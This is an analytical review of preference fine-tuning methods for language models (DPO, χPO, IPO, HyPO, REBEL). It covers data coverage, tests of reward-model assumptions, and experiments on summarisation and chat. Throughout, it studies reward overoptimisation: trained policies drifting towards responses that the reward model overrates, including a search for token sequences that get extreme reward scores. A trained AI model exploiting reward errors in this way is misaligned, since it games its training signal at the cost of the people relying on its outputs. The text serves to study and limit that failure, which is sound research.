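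Both tests can reject the assumption of a shared policy, but they do not measure how well the actual data policy covers the trained one. Measuring coverage requires the data policy's probability for each response sampled from the trained policy, which Chen and colleagues point out is generally unknown. It can be computed when the data came from models whose weights the developer has. If several such models contributed equal numbers of responses, the data policy's probability is the average of theirs.

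### Does one reward explain the votes?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that people prefer C to A should equal the log-odds for C over B plus those for B over A. Checking this requires many votes on each of the three pairs, so a dataset with one vote per pair is not enough. With 100 votes per pair in the running example, the difference between the two sides has a standard error of about 0.37, so only a discrepancy above about 0.7 would stand out from sampling noise. Pooling votes from people with different rewards can produce a discrepancy even when each individual is consistent.

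The same votes can be used to test realizability, the assumption that the class of reward models contains the true reward. The earlier reward model, which measures only evasiveness, predicts that people will choose C over B 50 per cent of the time, but they choose it 62 per cent of the time. If such a difference persists as the training set grows, the assumption is probably false. As with the other tests, a pass on responses that the reference policy often gives is little evidence of a pass on rare ones.

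### Where are the reward errors?

The penalties rest on the assumption that a reward model is less accurate further from the reference policy. To test this, a developer samples responses from the trained policy, sorts them into bins by density ratio, and has people compare each one with a new response from the reference policy to the same prompt. The developer then compares the actual win rate in each bin with the rate that the fitted reward model predicts. If the predicted rate exceeds the actual rate by a larger margin as the density ratio rises, the policy has moved towards responses that the reward model overrates.

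The number of votes needed depends on the size of the error. Suppose the fitted reward predicts that C beats A 73 per cent of the time, but C contains a mistake that makes it no better than A. Careful judges would choose C half the time, and about 40 votes in that bin would probably reveal the difference. An error of 0.1 in reward changes the win rate by 2.5 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 3,100 votes. The judges must also be better than the original annotators, or have more time or access to a checker, because people who overlook the same mistake would confirm the fitted reward.

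Policy samples can also improve estimates of errors under the reference. For any function of the error X,

E_ref[X²] = E_π[X²/ρ]

provided that the trained policy can give every response the reference can. A thousand reference samples in the running example contain about 10 copies of C, while a thousand samples from the reverse KL optimum contain about 260, each with a weight of 1/26. The developer therefore learns more about C from the same number of labels. The method works poorly if the trained policy has almost stopped giving some common reference response, because its few appearances would then have very large weights.

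The same labels can be used to estimate c, the correlation between fitted and true reward in the bounds of Laidlaw and colleagues. Overestimating c could make the penalty too weak, so a cautious developer would use the lower end of a confidence interval. Label noise lowers the measured correlation, but a second set of labels can be used to correct for this. If two judges' scores correlate at 0.5 and the fitted reward correlates at 0.58 with one judge, the corrected value is 0.58/√0.5 ≈ 0.82, assuming that the judges' errors are independent. As before, it is best to subtract each prompt's average from both rewards first.

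Errors on very rare responses barely affect the correlation, and a sample may not include any of those responses. If the reference gives C with probability 0.0001, there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 reference samples contain no C.

Tails are harder to measure because they depend on the most extreme responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes tests on two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. The researchers used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how fast a power-law tail falls. The estimator should stabilize if the tail is heavy. It did not stabilize for the Llama texts, and their scores looked approximately normal. Starling's scores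 on random tokens were more ambiguous.

The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of less than 0.03 in average score. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a tiny divergence brings an enormous gain.

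These tests examined the reward's scores, not its errors. The paper argues that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, because otherwise heavy tails in the error and the true reward would have to cancel. The sample size also limits what the tests can detect. If errors followed the t^(−3) tail from the earlier example, the largest of 16,000 would typically be about 25, compared with only about 5 for a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, so the sample would easily show the difference. But it would almost certainly not show a heavy tail that started only among the most extreme one in a million responses.

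### Removing covered responses from the data

The measurements so far show whether coverage is good, but not whether it affects the result. An experiment can test this by changing coverage while keeping everything else the same:

1. Choose a task with an answer checker and a benchmark policy, such as the reference restricted to correct answers.
2. Find the comparisons that include responses the benchmark uses. Remove half of them, then three quarters, seven eighths and finally all, and refill each dataset with other comparisons so that its size stays constant.
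3. Fit a new reward model to each dataset, with several random seeds.
4. Turn each fitted reward into a policy, and measure how far its true reward falls below the benchmark's.
5. Repeat the experiment with the same number of comparisons removed at random.

Training a policy in the fourth step would add optimisation failures. Huang, Block and colleagues offer an alternative that takes less compute, InferenceTimePessimism, which samples from the fixed reference and accepts each response with a probability proportional to its density ratio under the ½χ² optimum, so the accepted responses approximately follow that optimum. With a well-chosen β, the method's loss is at most a constant times √(C·ε²), which matches their lower bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, it needs about 1/β samples per answer, ignoring logarithmic factors. The same procedure for the reverse KL optimum may need as many as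 exp(1/β). A developer can also generate the reference responses once and rescore them with each new reward model.

Halving the number of relevant comparisons doubles the coverage factor C. A bound proportional to √(C/n) then rises by a factor of 1.41, and the fast-rate bound for reverse KL, which is proportional to C/n, doubles. Plotted against C on logarithmic axes, the two bounds have slopes of ½ and 1. The fast-rate bound concerns the penalised score, so a test of it has to measure the loss in that score instead of in true reward.

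A curve flatter than the bound would be consistent with the theory, since an upper bound allows smaller losses, but it would suggest that density ratios overstate how much data this reward model needs. A curve that stayed steeper than the bound would eventually cross it, which would suggest that another assumption, such as realizability, fails. If random removal caused as much loss as targeted removal, coverage of the benchmark's responses would not explain the loss.

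Removing all the relevant comparisons is the most informative step. In the running example, the density ratio between "always C" and the data becomes infinite once no comparison includes C. But if the reward is linear in completeness, Σ falls only from 0.059 to 0.041, and the standard error of C's fitted reward rises by about 20 per cent. A sudden failure at this step would be evidence for measuring coverage by density ratios, while a small increase in loss would be evidence for measuring it by features.

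If the dataset still contains rewordings of the removed answers, the reward model can learn from those, which could produce the second result by accident. The developer should therefore remove whole groups of similar responses. Pretraining may also enable a reward model to distinguish good answers from bad ones before it is trained on any comparisons. The experiment would then show little loss even though the remaining votes carry no information about C, and a reward model with different pretraining might do much worse on the same data.

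## Do trained models behave as the theory predicts?

In experiments on language models, DPO usually gets worse when training goes on too long or the penalty is too weak, as the theory predicts. Stronger penalties, more curved losses and fresh samples all reduce the damage. The evidence for the theory's explanation, poor coverage, is weaker. The results below include win rates and sometimes the KL divergence from the reference policy, but no measure of how well the comparisons cover the trained policy's responses. Poor coverage is therefore inferred from poor results, which could have other causes.

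Overoptimisation was known before these remedies existed. Huang and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and a 2024 paper by Rafailov and co-authors that extends the subject to DPO and similar methods. Researchers have seen the model's quality fall as it drifts from the reference policy, both with a separate reward model and with DPO.

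Four newer studies test parts of the theory on the task of summarizing Reddit posts. Three train on TL;DR, a public dataset of human comparisons between summaries. In the fourth, by Kim and colleagues, a reward model labels summaries that the policy has just written. In all four, another language model judges the results.

| Paper | Model | What the researchers varied | Judge | Reported uncertainty |
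|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | DPO or χPO, β, length of training | GPT-4o | Standard error, 3 seeds |
| Agarwal and colleagues | T5, 770 million | Loss function, use of the reference | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 95 per cent error bands |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia, 1.4 and 2.8 billion | KL penalty on fresh samples | GPT-4 | Standard deviation, 3 seeds |
| Kim and colleagues | Pythia, 1.4 billion | Fixed or fresh comparisons | GPT-5 mini | Standard deviation, 5 runs |

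Two of these tests violate the theory's common assumption that the reference policy generated the data. Huang and colleagues and Song and colleagues use reference policies built on Pythia models, which date from 2023. The human comparisons date from 2020, so these policies cannot have generated the summaries that people compared. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one policy serves as both anchor and data policy, but only in the first round.

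### Does a chi-squared penalty resist overoptimisation?

The theory predicts that DPO will fail when β is small, because its penalty then barely limits the density ratio, and that χPO will perform much better. Huang and colleagues trained models with both methods on about 92,900 comparisons, varying β and the number of passes through the data (epochs) but keeping the learning rate, batch size and optimiser the same. GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries with those in the fine-tuning dataset for 512 posts, so a win rate of 50 per cent means that the model's summaries were judged as good as the dataset's.

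The next table gives the win rates in per cent, with standard errors. The standard errors in the last column were calculated assuming the two methods' runs are independent.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 0.7 ± 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 5.8 ± 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 10.0 ± 1.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 35.9 ± 4.2 |
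| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 49.4 ± 2.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.1 ± 0.8 |

DPO clearly breaks down as predicted. With the weaker penalty, its summaries almost never win after four epochs, while χPO's still win about half the time. But both methods do best in the first row's setting, which the paper describes as standard for DPO, and there they are statistically tied. The table shows that χPO is much less sensitive to a bad choice of β or training length, but not that it produces a better model when both are well chosen. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst case.

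χPO is not immune either. At β = 0.05 its win rate falls by 8 points between the second and fourth epochs. The paper describes the method as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table differ only by a factor of ten.

Huang and colleagues also recorded results every 250 steps over two epochs. DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while χPO kept improving and levelled off in the second epoch. At the same β, χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. This fits the theory but may have a simpler explanation. As shown in earlier sections, the same β imposes a stronger penalty under χ² than under KL, so DPO with a larger β might have stayed just as close and done just as well. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would help settle this.

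The χPO in the experiment also differs from the one in the theorem. Large density ratios sometimes made training unstable, so the researchers replaced the link function ρ + log ρ with

ρ^α + γ log ρ

and limited extreme values. They searched over α = ¼ or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1, where α = γ = 1 gives the original. Judging by the settings they list, only the run with β = 0.05 and two epochs used the full chi-squared term. The other five used α = ¼, which gives a penalty stronger than KL but weaker than χ².

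The exponent makes a large difference. Suppose one response keeps its reference probability and another has an implicit reward higher by 1. At β = 0.005, the second response's density ratio is about 196 with the original link function, 1.6 billion with α = ¼ and γ = 0.1, and 7 × 10⁸⁶ with DPO. The results at this β are therefore evidence that a penalty stronger than KL prevents the collapse, but not that the full chi-squared penalty is necessary. Huang and colleagues state that the weaker penalties have similar guarantees with slower rates, but they do not write out the proof.

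The search gave χPO another advantage, since DPO had no corresponding parameters to tune. If four settings were equally good and each measured win rate had a standard error of 1.5 points, the best of the four would look about 1.5 points better than it was. That could explain the gap in the first row, but not the gaps in the other rows.

The theorems also do not account for the length of training. They describe the policy that exactly maximises the training objective, and extra epochs change neither that policy nor which responses the dataset covers. DPO's decline between the first and fourth epochs may mean that training is approaching a bad optimum, as the theory would suggest, or that the network is memorising noisy votes. The win rates are consistent with both explanations.

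### Do the loss function and the reference term matter?

The bound of Agarwal and colleagues gets looser as the loss gets flatter, so it is tighter for the squared loss of IPO than for the logistic loss of DPO. The theory gives a less definite prediction of what happens when developers drop the reference probabilities from the loss. Dropping them changes the target policy, and the researchers argue that the usual target, the reverse KL optimum, is desirable.

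To test both choices, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model on human-written summaries, then trained it with each combination of the two losses, with and without the reference. At regular intervals, they used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the model's summaries with those of the starting model for quality and conciseness.

With the logistic loss (DPO), both versions improved quickly, peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss (IPO), the model improved at a similar rate at first and then kept most of its gains. The margin for a compared pair is the logarithm of the winner's density ratio minus that of the loser's. By the end of training, it averaged about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. A margin of 73 means that training has multiplied the odds of the winner over the loser by about 10³².

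The probabilities of both summaries fell under either loss. Under the logistic loss they fell towards zero, and the rejected summary's fell faster, so the margin kept growing and the loss kept shrinking even as the model became less likely to write either one. The squared loss limits this growth because it is lowest at a margin of 1/β, which is 2 at the value of β used for the main results.

The curvatures given earlier for the end of training, about 0.0007 for DPO and 2 for IPO, agree with the theory's explanation. These published numbers seem to understate the contrast, because they match the curvature with respect to β times the margin, whereas the theorem uses the margin itself. With respect to the margin, the curvatures are about 0.000007 for DPO at β = 0.1 and 0.5 for IPO at β = 0.5, so IPO's is roughly 75,000 times DPO's instead of 3,000 times.

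Low curvature at the end of training could be a result of the collapse as well as a cause of it, because the logistic loss is flat only where margins are large. The squared loss may also do better simply because it moves the policy less, or partly because of the β values tested. The researchers tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each method. The logistic loss did best at 0.1, so its best value may be lower than any they tried. They found no significant difference between the three values for the squared loss.

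The paper concludes that dropping the reference term causes a small but consistent decline in quality, but its detailed results support this only for the squared loss. With the logistic loss, the versions with and without the term did equally well against the starting model. In direct comparisons, the version without the term was slightly ahead early on and far behind after about 5,000 steps, but by then both were producing poor summaries.

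Curvature cannot explain the effect of the reference, because curvature was almost the same with and without the reference. The change of target might explain it, and so might a change in how well the data cover that target, but the experiment did not measure this coverage. The effect may also be small because every version started from the reference policy, and a short training run keeps a policy fairly close to its starting point even if the loss does not include the reference.

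### Does sampling from the current policy help?

The theory gives two reasons to sample from the policy during training. Unlabelled samples let the learner measure and penalise the policy's divergence from the reference, while new labelled pairs improve the coverage of the data. Song and colleagues tested the first reason by training their HyPO method and DPO for one epoch on the same human comparisons. The next table gives the results, with standard deviations over three seeds in brackets.

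| Model | Method | Win rate, per cent | Reward-model score | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2 (2.5) | 0.16 (0.05) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4 (2.4) | 0.37 (0.05) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4 (0.4) | 2.43 (0.10) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5 (1.9) | 2.51 (0.13) | 49.0 (4.2) |

HyPO reduces the divergence and improves the summaries at both model sizes. The gain in win rate is about 4 points (standard error 2) for the smaller model and 6 points (standard error about 1) for the larger. In a longer run of five epochs, HyPO also drifted less from the reference than DPO did.

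These figures support the mechanism, but the KL divergences are far too large for the theorem to be useful. By the inequality in the previous section, HyPO's KL divergence of 27.1 implies an average density ratio of at least 6 × 10¹¹ relative to the reference, and DPO's 44.9 implies one of at least 3 × 10¹⁹. The KL-ball bound grows with such ratios, so it is vacuous for both methods. HyPO's advantage must come from something these worst-case ratios do not capture, such as the reward model's or the policy's ability to generalise from similar summaries.

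Here too, DPO might have reached the same divergence as HyPO with a larger β or earlier stopping. If it also matched HyPO's win rate at that divergence, the benefit would come from staying closer to the reference, and fresh samples would be only one way to do that. The theory does give a reason to expect more from fresh samples, because DPO's loss does not penalize probability that moves to responses outside the dataset.

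Song and colleagues repeated the comparison on general chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training only its last four layers on UltraFeedback to save computing power. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0 per cent for the starting model to 28.4 with DPO and 30.7 with HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, the average score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO and to 8.09 with HyPO. The results have no error bars.

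HyPO still has a lower win rate on summaries than PPO, a standard method for training against a separate reward model. The researchers acknowledge that their theory may therefore not explain all of the advantage of full RLHF. They suggest that a separately trained reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one.

Kim and colleagues test the second reason for sampling, better coverage. In each of the five rounds of their summarisation experiment, the current policy writes two summaries of each post, a larger reward model labels the pair, and DPO updates the policy. The comparison model trains for five epochs on the pairs from the first round only. Both use β = 0.1. The model trained on fresh pairs improved substantially more in win rate and reward, while the comparison model levelled off early and then got worse.

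This agrees with the coverage improvement principle, but the two models' training data differs in amount as well as source. After five rounds, one model has learned from five sets of labelled pairs and the other from the same set five times. A third model, trained on five sets of new pairs from the original policy, would separate the effect of better coverage from that of more data.

The same paper reports results on general chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Besides DPO, it tests three methods that learn from a reward model's scores:

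- Preference distillation trains on the win probability that the scores imply, instead of on a single vote.
- REBEL fits the policy's log-probability gaps to differences in score and resets the anchor to the latest policy in each round.
- Calibrated distillation modifies REBEL by subtracting part of the reward that the policy has already learned.

The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent. The starting model scored 32.0.

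| Method | Fixed pairs, last epoch | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Calibrated distillation | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

With fixed pairs, DPO and preference distillation were trained for three epochs and REBEL for five. Fresh pairs did better in every comparison available in the table. However, DPO on fixed pairs scored slightly higher on two general benchmarks, with 57.2 against 55.5 on TruthfulQA and 65.6 against 64.5 on the ARC science questions.

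The theorem predicts that DPO's distance from its target will shrink by a constant factor each round. DPO's win rate rose by 7.9, 3.3 and then 2.3 points. The gains shrank, as expected, but the ratio between successive gains rose from 0.42 to 0.68. Three rounds without error bars are too few to tell whether convergence was geometric. The theorem also concerns distance from the penalised optimum rather than win rate.

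REBEL's decline after the third round seems to support the earlier warning by Kim and colleagues that repeated resets make a policy collapse onto its highest-scoring responses, but the experiment's penalty weights do not fit that explanation well. The experiment used β = 10⁻⁶ in the first round, 10⁻⁴ in the second and 10⁻² in the remaining three. With exact optimisation, each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β), which is exp(1,000,000r) in the first round and only exp(100r) in each of the last three. Nearly all of the collapse should therefore have happened in the first round, before the win rate rose by another 3 points. Real training is evidently far from exact, so the later decline of 0.9 points may come from optimisation or from noise.

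### Do the predicted rates appear?

The simulations described earlier from the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues are the clearest checks of the rates, and their results agree with the theorems. The coverage is known because the researchers chose the reference policies themselves.

The change in coverage on the digit task was modest. A policy that always names the correct digit has an average density ratio of 10 when the reference chooses all ten digits equally often. The uneven reference gives "0" a probability of 0.55 and every other digit 0.05, which raises the average to about 18 if all digits are equally common. A bound proportional to coverage would rise by about 80 per cent. But coverage can differ by many orders of magnitude for long text, and Zhao and colleagues point only to heuristics for approximating their coverage measure with neural networks.

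The four language-model studies cannot confirm the fast rate. None of them varies the number of comparisons while keeping everything else fixed, and all of them measure quality by win rate instead of penalised score. The running example shows why the measure matters. Suppose a learner at β = 0.25 estimates each reward from numerical scores with a noise variance of 1. Its expected penalised loss is approximately

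44/n

while its average true reward differs from the optimum's by an error with a standard deviation of about

6/√n

The error in true reward can go in either direction, because the penalised optimum is not the policy with the highest true reward.

| Number of scores | Expected penalised loss | Typical error in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0044 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.00044 | 0.02 |

Win rates depend on the true quality of the responses, so they would follow the slower rate in the last column even if the theorem were correct. To test the fast rate on a language model, researchers therefore need a trusted reward on a known scale, so that they can subtract the KL penalty from it.

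The four studies also leave the effect of coverage untested, since none runs the removal experiment proposed in the previous section. Kim and colleagues come closest by changing where the pairs come from, but they do not measure how much this improves coverage. All four studies use language models as judges, and a judge that shares the reward model's preferences could reward the same mistakes. The largest model tested has 8 billion parameters, so the studies provide no direct evidence about much larger models. A larger model might generalise better from the responses that people compared, or it might be better at finding responses that the reward model overrates.
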